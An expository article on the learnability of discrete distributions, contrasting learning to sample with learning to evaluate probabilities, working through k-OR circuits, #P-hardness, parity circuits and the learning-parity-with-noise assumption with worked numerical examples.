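# Learning to sample from a distribution versus learning to compute its probabilities

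## Two ways to represent a probability distribution

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome of a random process a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose a loaded die shows a six half the time and each of the other faces one time in ten. A table of these six probabilities describes the die completely. Someone can use the table to look up the probability of a four, or to imitate the die by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and translating it into a face. A number below 0.1 means a one, a number from 0.1 to 0.2 means a two, and so on, with 0.5 or above meaning a six. With so few outcomes, anyone who knows the probabilities can also produce throws.

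Theorists usually take the outcomes to be strings of n bits, since any digital object is such a string. The table needs an entry for each of the 2^n strings, which makes about 1.3 × 10^30 entries at n = 100. A hundred bits is only enough for a black-and-white picture of ten pixels by ten, or a dozen typed characters, yet a machine that read a billion entries a second would need some 40 trillion years to read the whole table. Nobody could fill in the table from draws (outcomes that the distribution produces at random) either, because a million draws would leave almost every entry blank.

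Many distributions over long strings still have short descriptions. If each of the hundred bits is an independent toss that gives 1 with probability 0.9, either of two short programs can replace the table. One makes the hundred tosses and prints the result. The other takes a string and multiplies together 0.9 for every 1 and 0.1 for every 0. The first is a generator, an efficient program that turns random bits into draws from the distribution. The second is an evaluator, an efficient program that takes an outcome and returns its probability.

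Both programs are trivial to write for the biased tosses. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) studied a learner that sees only draws from an unknown distribution and must produce one program or the other. They found that the problem can be easy or intractable depending on which program the learner must produce.

### The 1994 definitions

The definitions measure a program by the size of a Boolean circuit, which is the number of gates in a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so the definitions concern a class of distributions with members for every n and describe how circuit size grows with n.

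A class of distributions has polynomial-size generators if, for some polynomial p, every distribution D over n-bit strings in the class has a circuit of at most p(n) gates that turns uniformly random input bits into n output bits that follow D exactly. The number of random input bits, r(n), is also a polynomial in n. For example, a single AND gate with two random input bits generates a coin flip that lands heads a quarter of the time. A class has polynomial-size evaluators if every D in it has a circuit of at most p(n) gates that takes any n-bit string and outputs its probability under D in binary. If p(n) = n^3, a circuit for n = 100 can have up to a million gates, far fewer than the 2^100 possible strings.

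These definitions require only that the circuits exist, not that a learner can find them. Every class that Kearns and colleagues study has polynomial-size generators, but only some also have polynomial-size evaluators. Other distributions have no polynomial-size generator, and *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026) deals partly with these.

The learning model follows Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner infers a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. The algorithm's designer knows the class of distributions but not which member is the target. The algorithm can request independent draws from the target, each taking one time step, but has no access to the random bits used to generate them. It also receives an error bound epsilon and a failure probability delta. It must output a circuit, called the hypothesis, that with probability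 at least 1 - delta is within epsilon of the target in KL divergence, a measure of error explained below. The model allows for failure because an unlucky set of draws can mislead any learner. The running time must be polynomial in n, 1/epsilon and 1/delta.

A class is efficiently learnable with a generator if an algorithm of this kind outputs a generator for every target in the class. The same definition applies to evaluators. An evaluator must define a distribution, with values that sum to 1, because otherwise a circuit that returned 1 for every string would look better than a perfect hypothesis.

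Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) repeat these definitions almost unchanged in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. Learning with an evaluator is close to what statisticians call density estimation, and learning with a generator is now usually called "learning to sample". Risteski and Vuong (2026) use the newer name in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, and they distinguish both tasks from parameter learning, which aims to recover the numbers in a known formula for the distribution. Knowing those numbers does not always give an efficient way to sample.

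### Measuring the error of a hypothesis

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a draw from the target D with a code built for the hypothesis Q. It equals the sum, over all outcomes x, of D(x) × log2(D(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose that D is a fair coin and that Q lands heads a quarter of the time. The best code for Q uses log2(1/0.25) = 2 bits for heads and log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for tails. Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over long runs of tosses. On tosses of the fair coin, this code averages 1.2075 bits per toss, while the best code for a fair coin uses exactly 1. The KL divergence is therefore 0.2075 bits. Swapping the two coins gives 0.189 bits, so the KL divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

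Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, the distance between their distributions is 0.25. The distance also equals half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between the two probabilities.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) gives the inequality for KL divergence in bits: the total variation distance is at most √((ln 2)/2 · KL), or about 0.589 √KL. For the two coins, this bound is 0.268, slightly above the true distance of 0.25. A small total variation distance, however, does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the target lands heads 99 times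 in 100 and the hypothesis always lands heads, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because a code built for the hypothesis has no codeword for tails.

A learner that succeeds in KL divergence also succeeds in total variation distance, with a suitable change of epsilon. A proof that no efficient learner can get close in total variation distance therefore rules out success in KL divergence too, which makes it the stronger result, as Sweke and colleagues point out. They strengthened one of the 1994 hardness theorems in this way. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the field by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), defines distribution learning with total variation distance.

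A learner that ignores its draws can always output the uniform distribution, which gives every string probability 2^-n. The matching code writes each string out in full, in n bits, so its score, the excess length, is n minus the entropy of the target (the average length, in bits, of the best code for it). Entropy is never negative, so the score is at most n, and it equals n when the target always produces the same string. Kearns and colleagues use n bits as the score that even a weak learning algorithm has to beat.

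A learner that stores its draws and replays them at random can do worse. Suppose the target spreads its probability evenly over 2^50 of the 2^100 strings of length 100, and the hypothesis replays a million stored draws. A string outside the store has probability above 0.999999999 under the target and zero under the hypothesis, so the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1. The KL divergence is infinite, for the same reason as with the coin that never lands tails. If the hypothesis instead outputs a uniformly random string half the time, the KL divergence becomes finite but is still about 51 bits, because each unseen string of the target has probability 2^-101 instead of 2^-50. The uniform distribution alone has a KL divergence of 50 bits. Replaying stored draws works for a die, where a few dozen throws show every face, but fails when most of the probability lies on strings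 the learner has not seen.

### Turning one program into the other

With unlimited computing time, the distinction between a generator and an evaluator would not matter, because either program could be converted into the other. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) gives both conversions.

One can compute an outcome's probability from a generator that uses r random bits by running it on all 2^r possible inputs, counting the inputs that yield the outcome, and dividing by 2^r. The AND gate takes four runs, and only the input 11 yields a 1, so the probability of a 1 is 1/4. A generator with 100 random bits would take 2^100 runs, which is as impractical as the table described at the outset. Running the generator a manageable number of times and recording frequencies works only for common outcomes. A string with probability 2^-50 turns up about once in 10^15 runs,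 and in a distribution over long strings, every outcome may be at least that rare.

One way to draw from an evaluator is to put the strings in order, pick a random number u between 0 and 1, and add up the probabilities in that order until the total exceeds u. The draw is the last string added. The table of the loaded die produced throws this way. Its running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, so u = 0.37 gives a four. The method inverts the cumulative distribution, and with n-bit strings it may have to add up nearly 2^n terms.

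Rejection sampling avoids adding up probabilities. It proposes a uniformly random n-bit string x and keeps it with probability D(x)/M, where M is the largest probability that D gives to any string. Otherwise it proposes another. On average it needs 2^n × M proposals, which is 1 if D is uniform and 2^n if D puts all its weight on one string.

These methods treat the program as a black box, but its internal structure sometimes allows a faster method, as with the biased tosses. Autoregressive language models are a much more important example. They can both sample and evaluate because they give the probability of each next symbol after the ones before it. But nobody has found an efficient conversion that works for every generator or every evaluator, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists.

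### Three kinds of failure

A learner that cannot deliver the program it owes may be up against quite different obstacles.

Kearns and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting, some distributions generated by circuits of OR gates have no small evaluator, even though an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the circuits from samples. It would be unreasonable to require any learner to produce a small evaluator for such a class, whatever its algorithm and however much data it has.

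In other classes each distribution has a small evaluator, and the difficulty is identifying it from draws. The draws can contain enough information, since a learner with unlimited time could try every circuit of the permitted size and keep the one that fits best. But the number of circuits grows exponentially with that size, and for some classes there is good evidence that no efficient search exists. Kearns and colleagues give such evidence for strings produced by small probabilistic automata and for a biased coin whose tosses are hidden inside large numbers.

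A learner can also obtain a correct evaluator and still be unable to build a generator. This is counterintuitive, since producing an example seems easier than calculating its probability. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* constructs a class of distributions for which learning an evaluator is efficient but learning even an approximate generator is infeasible. The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Sweke and colleagues call the two learning problems incomparable because an efficient solution to one does not imply an efficient solution to the other.

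If a small evaluator exists but the learner cannot find it, someone who has it could remove the difficulty by sharing it or answering questions about it. This help is impossible when there is no small evaluator.

### What the learner receives and what it must produce

That possibility of outside help is a reason to describe a learning problem by both the learner's access to the target and the output it must produce. In the 1994 model, the required output varies, but the learner always gets only samples. Someone copying a language model may have more access, because some models have an interface that reports the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The person can then train a new model on those probabilities as well as on text.

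| The learner receives | Required output: a generator | Required output: an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Draws only | The 1994 model with a generator (learning to sample); a copier who has only a language model's text and wants a model that writes like it | The 1994 model with an evaluator; a copier who has only text and wants the original's probabilities |
| Probabilities | A copier who can read the original's token probabilities and wants a model that writes like it | A copier who can read the original's token probabilities and wants to reproduce them |

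The copier's position thus depends on the interface and the purpose of the copy. The lower row also needs a qualification, because the probabilities of whole strings may be of little use without samples. If the target puts its weight on 2^50 of the 2^100 strings, a learner that queries strings of its own choosing will almost certainly get a probability of zero every time. Copiers of language models rarely have this problem, because an interface that returns probabilities normally supplies text too, and gives the probabilities one token at a time.

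A hardness proof for one cell of the table does not carry over to the others. Kearns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a class of distributions that is hard to learn from draws, even when the learner's output is a generator. Risteski and Vuong observe that the same class becomes easy once the learner has an explicit description of the function. They constructed other distributions that stay hard to sample even when the learner has both the exact parameters and draws. Neither row of the table quite covers this form of access. Sweke and colleagues extend the scheme to quantum computers as learners and quantum states in place of ordinary draws.

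### One-way functions and hardness under an assumption

Most of the evidence that a learning problem is hard comes from cryptography, whose basic object is the one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. Inverting f at a value y means finding any input that f maps to y. Infeasible means that every efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the length of x. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. The product is quick to compute, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors.

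A generator is a function from random bits to outcomes. Converting it into an evaluator requires counting the inputs that lead to a given outcome. If the generator is a one-way function, no efficient algorithm can reliably find even one of those inputs.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P equalled NP, every efficiently computable function would be easy to invert, so a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It is not known whether P being different from NP would imply that one-way functions exist. Goldberg and colleagues describe the possibilities using five "worlds" that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo distinguished in 1995, and nobody knows which of them is the real one. In the world he called Pessiland, some problems are hard even on typical inputs, but every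 candidate one-way function can be inverted efficiently, so secure cryptography is impossible.

Hardness theorems about learning depend on cryptographic assumptions. Their proofs show that an efficient learner could be used to break some cryptographic scheme, so if the scheme is secure, no such learner exists. Kearns and colleagues use this argument to prove that, if one-way functions exist, the class of all distributions with generators of some fixed polynomial size is not efficiently learnable, either with a generator or with an evaluator.

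Such a theorem is stronger when its assumption is weaker. Degwekar and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions a minimal assumption because much of cryptography needs it. Other results assume that one particular problem is hard, and an efficient algorithm for that problem would remove their basis without affecting the rest of cryptography. The assumption can also be about learning. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* shows that if PAC learning is hard when the inputs come from distributions that can be sampled efficiently, then learning to sample is also hard.

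These theorems rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every member of a class in time polynomial in n. Many members could still be easy, including the ones that occur in practice. Goldberg and colleagues likewise argue that the successes of machine learning in general do not contradict the hardness results, because those results concern unrestricted circuits, and nobody has shown that the algorithms in use can learn such circuits.

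## Circuits of OR gates: easy to sample, hard to evaluate

An OR gate outputs 0 if all of its input bits are 0 and outputs 1 otherwise. Suppose a machine tosses three fair coins, a, b and c, and shows only two bits, a OR b and b OR c. Each visible bit is 0 with probability 1/4. Both are 0 with probability 1/8, because this happens only when all three coins come up 0. The probability would be 1/16 if the two bits were independent, but they share the coin b.

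Kearns and colleagues call the output distribution of such a circuit a k-OR distribution. Each of the n output bits is the OR of at most k hidden random bits, and a hidden bit may feed any number of gates. The circuit needs at most kn hidden bits, so it is a small generator for the distribution. Computing the probability of a given output string is much harder because of the 1s in the string.

If a gate outputs 0, all of its inputs are 0, so the probability that several gates all output 0 is 2^-u, where u is the number of distinct hidden bits that feed them. If a gate outputs 1, we know only that at least one of its inputs is 1. We can still compute the probability that both gates in the example output 1 by inclusion-exclusion. We start from 1, subtract the probability that each gate outputs 0, and add back the probability that both do, which gives 1 - 1/4 - 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. But the sum has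 one term for every subset of the gates required to output 1, so a string with a hundred ones would need 2^100 terms. The first theorem in the 1994 paper shows that no shortcut is likely to work for every string. The second gives an algorithm that learns the circuit using only how often gates output 0 together.

### Turning a formula into an output string

The probability of 5/8 is also the fraction of assignments to a, b and c that satisfy the logical formula (a or b) and (b or c), because both gates output 1 exactly when this formula is true. A formula like this, which joins two-variable "or" clauses with "and" and negates nothing, is called a monotone 2-CNF formula. Finding one satisfying assignment is trivial, since setting every variable to 1 always works. But Valiant showed in 1979 that an efficient method for counting all of them would yield an efficient method for counting the solutions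 of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Kearns and colleagues use a single circuit for all formulas with m variables. The output string specifies the formula, so one evaluator has to handle every formula. With a separate circuit for each formula and one gate per clause, the probability of the all-ones string would also give the number of satisfying assignments, but this would not rule out small evaluators. The definition allows a different evaluator for each distribution, so the evaluator for each circuit could store that probability.

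The circuit has a hidden bit x_i for each variable and a hidden switch z_ij for each of the l = m(m - 1)/2 possible clauses (x_i or x_j). Each clause gets two outputs. The control output w_ij copies the switch z_ij, and the clause output y_ij is z_ij OR x_i OR x_j. No gate has more than three inputs, so this is a 3-OR distribution.

The output string that encodes a formula has w_ij equal to 0 for every clause in the formula, w_ij equal to 1 for every other possible clause, and all the clause outputs equal to 1. If w_ij is 1, the switch must also be 1, which turns the clause off by making y_ij 1 whatever the variables are. If w_ij is 0, the switch must be 0, which leaves the clause on, so y_ij is 1 only if x_i or x_j is 1. All l switches take the required values with probability 2^-l, and when they do, the clause outputs are all 1 exactly if the variables satisfy the formula. The probability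 of the string is therefore 2^-l times the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

With three variables there are three possible clauses, so the circuit has six hidden bits and six outputs. For the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the control outputs w12 and w23 are 0, w13 is 1, and the three clause outputs are 1. The switches match with probability 1/8. If x2 is 1, the formula holds for all four settings of x1 and x3, and if x2 is 0, it holds only when x1 and x3 are both 1. So 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, and the output string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone who could compute this probability could multiply it by 64 to get the count of 5.

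With 100 variables, the circuit has 9,900 outputs, and an exact evaluator for it would solve the counting problem for all 2^4950 formulas over those variables.

### The assumption about counting

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that ask for the number of solutions, where each solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in #P. Theorem 1 of the 1994 paper states that, for any k of at least 3, computing the probability of a given output string is #P-hard for a fixed sequence of k-OR circuits. It follows that k-OR distributions have polynomial-size evaluators only if every function in #P has polynomial-size circuits.

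Few theorists believe that #P has small circuits. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, so such circuits would solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They would also invert every candidate one-way function. Assuming that #P has no small circuits is therefore safer than making the assumptions that cryptography depends on. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that by Toda's theorem the whole polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on top of NP, reduces to #P. But nobody has proved that any #P function requires more than polynomial time, let alone more than polynomial-size circuits.

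In November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released, within hours of each other, computer-checked proofs of an algebraic analogue of the assumption, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The proofs show that circuits restricted to addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computing the permanent is #P-complete (#P-hard and itself in #P) even when all the entries are 0 or 1.

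Evaluators are Boolean circuits, which operate on individual bits and may be much more powerful. Fortnow points out that the algebraic theorem does not imply its Boolean counterpart, and even that counterpart would apply only to circuits with few layers. The assumption behind Theorem 1 is therefore still unproved.

Exact evaluation has nevertheless become faster in principle. In a k-OR distribution, every 0 in the output string fixes some hidden bits at 0. Once those bits are removed, the 1s form a monotone formula with at most k variables per clause, so any algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas can compute the string's probability exactly. Until October 2026, many theorists accepted the exponential-time hypothesis, which implies that for clauses of three variables this counting takes time 2^(cn) in the worst case, for n variables and some constant c above 0. Fortnow's *The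 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives a method for counting solutions.

These running times are far above any polynomial, so they do not conflict with Theorem 1. They also don't help in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

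### Rebuilding the circuit from draws

Theorem 2 shows that a learner can still recover the whole circuit from samples when k is small. The learner cannot see the hidden bits, but it can find out how many of them any two gates share.

Suppose a machine outputs a OR b and b OR c, and the learner knows only that it is looking at two OR gates. In a thousand draws, each output is 0 about 250 times. A gate with s inputs is 0 with probability 2^-s, so each gate has two inputs. Both outputs are 0 about 125 times, or one time in eight, so the gates have three distinct inputs between them and must share one (2 + 2 - 3 = 1). If they shared no inputs, both outputs would be 0 about 62 times, and if they shared both inputs, about 250 times. The algorithm can get an exact answer from a random sample with high probability, because the number of inputs is a whole number and each extra input halves the probability,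 so a rough estimate is enough.

Pairs of gates do not always determine the structure. Suppose the machine has a third two-input gate that shares one input with each of the first two gates. It could be b OR d, where d is a new hidden bit, or a OR c.

| Gates that are all 0 | Probability if the third gate is b OR d | Probability if the third gate is a OR c |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First and third | 1/8 | 1/8 |
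| Second and third | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All three | 1/16 | 1/8 |

A learner that checked only single gates and pairs could not tell these two machines apart, but one that also checked how often all three gates output 0 could. The three gates have four distinct inputs in the machine with b OR d and three in the machine with a OR c. By inclusion-exclusion, the number of inputs that all three gates share is 4 - 6 + 3 = 1 in the first machine and 3 - 6 + 3 = 0 in the second.

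The full algorithm reconstructs the circuit one gate at a time. Suppose it has already placed the first i - 1 gates correctly, except for the names of the hidden bits, which don't affect the output. It groups the hidden bits placed so far into blocks, putting two bits in the same block if they feed exactly the same gates. Bits in the same block are interchangeable, so the algorithm needs only the number of bits from each block that feed the new gate. It connects that many from each block, chosen arbitrarily. Any remaining inputs to the new gate are new hidden bits.

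To count the inputs that a block shares with the new gate, the algorithm needs the sizes of intersections among several gates' input sets. A full description of a block might involve every gate placed so far, and a learner would almost never see a hundred gates at 0 together. Kearns and colleagues show that k of the earlier gates are always enough to identify the block. The first can be any gate that the block feeds. Its inputs, at most k of them, are the candidates for the block. As long as the candidates include a bit from outside the block, some other gate separates that bit from the block, and adding this gate removes at least one candidate. The process therefore ends after at most k gates.

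A combinatorial theorem by Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky reduces the work further. It implies that the sizes of the intersections of at most 2 log2 k + 2 input sets determine the sizes of the intersections of more sets. With k = 16, for example, the algorithm needs to consider at most 10 gates at a time instead of 17. It then searches the new gate's possible connections until it finds one that agrees with all the measured intersections.

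The running time is on the order of n^2 × (2k)^(2k + log k + 1) × (log^2 k + log(n/delta)), where delta is the allowed probability of failure. The error bound epsilon does not appear because, when the algorithm succeeds, its circuit generates the target distribution exactly, so the KL divergence is zero. The time is polynomial in n for any fixed k, and also when k grows no faster than about log n / log log n.

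The middle factor grows quickly, from 4,096 for k = 2 to about 5 million for k = 3 and more than 10^31 for k = 10. This is because gates with many inputs are rarely 0, and several of them are almost never 0 together, so the learner has to wait too long for the events it needs.

The problem becomes easy again when every gate has many inputs, because the output is almost always all ones. With a hundred gates of at least 18 inputs each, this happens more than 999 times in 1,000. A learner can ignore the circuit's structure, give nearly all the probability to the all-ones string and spread the rest evenly over the other strings. This hypothesis works as both an evaluator and a generator. The interesting cases have small k, where the outputs vary and shared inputs create complicated correlations.

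### Exact and approximate evaluation

After running the algorithm, the learner has a complete description of the target and can produce any number of new draws. Theorem 1 implies that the learner still cannot efficiently compute the exact probability of every string.

In the learning model, however, the evaluator only has to be close to the target in KL divergence, so it may be badly wrong about strings that hardly ever occur. Kearns and colleagues therefore call it "unlikely" that k-OR distributions are efficiently learnable with an evaluator, and do not claim to have proved it impossible. Tewari also describes the separation in terms of whether an efficient evaluator exists, which is what Theorem 1 addresses.

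The gap matters even for the circuit in the proof of Theorem 1. A string encodes a formula exactly when every clause output is 1, which requires the switch to be 1 for every pair of variables that are both 0. With a hundred variables, a typical draw sets about half of them to 0. That makes more than a thousand such pairs, and the chance that all their switches are 1 is minute. The strings that encode formulas have a total probability of about 1.6 × 10^-25, so a learner would never see one.

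The strings that do occur are easy to evaluate. The control outputs reveal all 4,950 switches. Whenever a clause output is 0, both of its variables must be 0. Once a variable is known to be 0, any clause that contains it and has its switch at 0 reveals the other variable. These deductions recover all hundred variables, except with a probability below 10^-10. Exactly one setting of the 5,050 hidden bits then produces the string, so its probability is 2^-5050. An evaluator that returns this value for all such strings, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others, has a KL divergence from the target of less than a millonth of a bit. So a small evaluator can closely approximate the distribution of this circuit, even though evaluating it exactly is #P-hard.

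This does not show that every k-OR distribution has one. In other circuits, a typical output string may be compatible with an enormous number of hidden settings, and the evaluator has to estimate how many. Random guessing works if a large share of the settings fit, as with 5 out of 8, but not if the share is exponentially small. For such counting problems, estimating the number of solutions is about as hard as drawing one at random. The learned generator does not help draw one, because it sets its hidden bits at random and cannot be made to produce a particular string.

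The algorithm of Theorem 2 recovers the circuit, so the remaining question is whether a known circuit can be turned into a good approximate evaluator, which is no longer a question about learning. If it can, k-OR distributions with small k are learnable both with a generator and with an approximate evaluator, and they separate generators only from exact evaluators. Under a cryptographic assumption, the 1994 paper's hidden coin separates the two learning tasks even when the evaluator may be approximate.

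For richer circuits, there is evidence that approximating the probabilities is hard too. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) considers two circuits whose output distributions have a total variation distance of either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can tell which is the case in general, but good approximate evaluators would make it easy. One could sample x repeatedly from the first circuit, estimate the probabilities C(x) and D(x) that the first and second circuits give to each sample, and average 1 - D(x)/C(x), replacing negative values with zero. With enough samples, this average would approximate the total variation distance.

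The paper uses this problem to show that approximate evaluation is hard for Bayes nets, models that specify the distribution of each variable given a few others. It represents each gate of a circuit as a variable, so the circuit's output distribution is the distribution of some of the variables in the net. Evaluation is hard even though the evaluator's designer has the full description of the net. But the proof relies on circuits with many layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it does not carry over to a single layer of OR gates.

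## Parity circuits, noisy parity and pseudorandom functions

A parity gate adds its input bits modulo 2, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single layer of these gates looks much like the layer of OR gates in the last section, but it makes the circuit a system of linear equations, which is easy to solve.

Suppose a machine tosses three fair coins, a, b and c, and shows four bits: y1 = a + b, y2 = b + c, y3 = a + c and y4 = a + b + c, with all sums taken modulo 2. Adding the first two bits gives a + 2b + c, which is a + c because 2b is 0 modulo 2, so y3 always equals y1 + y2. No sum of the first three bits gives y4, because each of them involves two coins and any sum of them involves an even number, while y4 involves three. Someone who has seen the first three bits still has a 50% chance of guessing the fourth.

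Kearns and colleagues use the fact that every parity circuit behaves this way. Each output bit is either a fixed sum of earlier output bits or a coin flip independent of them. If l of the bits are coin flips, the circuit can produce 2^l different strings, each with probability 2^-l. In the example, l = 3. The string 1011 satisfies the rule, since 1 + 0 = 1, so its probability is 1/8, while 1001 violates it and has probability 0.

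A learner can find these rules without knowing anything about the hidden coins. It takes the output bits in order and, for each one, looks for a sum of earlier bits that matches it in every draw. For y3 in the example, it needs numbers u1 and u2, each 0 or 1, with y3 = u1·y1 + u2·y2. A draw that begins 101 gives u1 = 1, a draw that begins 011 gives u2 = 1, and all later draws fit these values. For y4, it needs new numbers u1, u2 and u3 with y4 = u1·y1 + u2·y2 + u3·y3. The draws 1011, 0110 and 1100 give u1 + u3 = 1, u2 + u3 = 0 and u1 + u2 = 0. Adding the first two equations gives u1 + u2 = 1, which contradicts the third, so y4 must be a fresh flip.

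A sum can match a fresh coin flip by chance, but the match is unlikely to last over many draws. At the i-th bit there are 2^(i-1) candidate sums, and each matches m coin flips with probability 2^-m. After i + 19 draws, the probability that any candidate survives is at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, can search the candidates in polynomial time. By Theorem 8 of the 1994 paper, parity distributions are efficiently learnable with both an exact generator and an exact evaluator.

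In a parity circuit with h hidden bits, unlike in an OR circuit, exactly 2^(h-l) settings of the hidden bits produce each possible string, so they don't need to be counted.

### A parity hidden by noise

Gaussian elimination works only if every equation is true, so Kearns and colleagues consider a distribution whose samples sometimes give false equations. The first n - 1 bits are fair coin flips. The last bit is the parity of a secret subset S of them, except that it is wrong with probability eta.

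With eta = 0.1, one draw in ten gives a false equation, and the learner cannot tell which. Adding equations together makes an error more likely, because a sum of k equations is true with probability (1 + 0.8^k)/2. That is 82% for two equations and 50.0007% for fifty. Elimination with a hundred unknowns typically adds about fifty equations to isolate each one, so its answers would be practically no better than random guesses.

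A probabilistic automaton, a very simple machine with a finite number of states, can produce this distribution. At each step it emits a 0 or a 1 with probabilities that depend on its current state, and the current state and the emitted bit determine the next state. The automaton for a noisy parity has two tracks of states, numbered 0 and 1, and its current track gives the parity of the bits emitted so far at positions in S. It starts on track 0 and emits fair coin flips, switching tracks whenever it emits a 1 at a position in S. At the last step it emits the number of its current track with probability 1 - eta and the opposite bit with probability eta.

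For n = 4, let S contain positions 1 and 3. An automaton that emits 110 crosses to the 1-track at the first bit. It stays there at the second bit because position 2 is not in S, and at the third because the bit is 0. The string 1101 therefore has probability 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125, and 1100 has probability 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.0125.

Anyone who knows S can write a small generator and a small evaluator. Theorem 16 shows that a learner with an evaluator can find S. Given the first n - 1 bits, x, the learner evaluates both completions, x0 and x1, and takes the more probable one. With an exact evaluator and eta = 0.1, the completion with the correct parity is nine times as probable as the other.

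An approximate evaluator is good enough too. Its KL divergence from the target is the sum of two nonnegative terms, the error on the first n - 1 bits and the average error on the last bit given the others. If the evaluator ranks the wrong completion of x first, it gives the right one less than half of their combined probability, while the target gives it 1 - eta. The KL divergence for that last bit is then more than 1 - H(eta), where H(eta) is the entropy of a coin with bias eta. For eta = 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits, so the bound is 0.531 bits. Ranking the completions wrongly for 1% of the x's would therefore contribute at least 0.0053 bits to the total, so any evaluator with a smaller KL divergence predicts the parity correctly for more than 99% of the x's.

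The learner uses these predictions to find S one position at a time. Flipping bit i of x changes the parity exactly when i is in S, so the learner compares the predictions for x and for x with bit i flipped. It repeats this for several random x's in case some predictions are wrong.

The uniform distribution, which ignores S, has a KL divergence of 0.531 bits from the target for every n. For long strings, this is far below the n bits that a weak learner has to beat. All of the difficulty is in reducing the divergence further, which a learner must be able to do because efficient learning requires reaching any accuracy the user chooses.

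Kearns and colleagues assume that, for some constant eta between 0 and 1/2, no efficient algorithm can learn parities from uniformly random examples whose labels are each wrong with probability eta. Under this noisy parity assumption, distributions produced by small probabilistic automata are not efficiently learnable with an evaluator. This result covers approximate evaluators, unlike the #P-hardness result for OR circuits.

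### The assumption in 2026

Cryptographers call the problem learning parity with noise, or LPN. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) explains that it amounts to decoding a random linear code. Coding theorists had worked on that decoding problem for decades. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) dates LPN's use as a hardness assumption to the early 1990s and lists encryption schemes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that depend on it.

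Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published the main improvement on exhaustive search in 2003. Their algorithm starts with an enormous supply of equations so that it can add very few of them together, which keeps the noise down. With 256 unknowns, for example, it could divide them into four blocks of 64. Adding two equations with the same coefficients in the first block cancels that block. After three rounds, only the last block remains, and each surviving equation is a sum of eight original equations, so it is true with probability 58%. If the algorithm starts with several hundred times 2^64 equations, enough of the survivors will contain just one unknown for a majority vote to determine its value. This takes far less work than trying 2^256 subsets, but it is still infeasible in practice.

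In general, the method needs 2^(O(n/log n)) draws and a similar amount of time, but a learner in the 1994 model has only polynomially many draws. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes how Vadim Lyubashevsky got around this limit in 2005 by adding the available equations in many combinations to make synthetic ones. The synthetic equations are noisier, and the time rises to 2^(O(n/log log n)).

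Those two running times were still the best known in June 2026, when Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, called the problem's hardness a foundational assumption of cryptography. For learners with fewer draws, they give a time of 2^(O(eta·n)), which is exponential when eta is constant. Newer algorithms address related problems. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems*, from September 2026, gives an algorithm that certifies that no choice of the unknowns comes close to satisfying a given system, and *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* gives algorithms for parities of few bits with little noise. Researchers also continue to build on the assumption. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* used it to prove a new hardness result about learning from samples.

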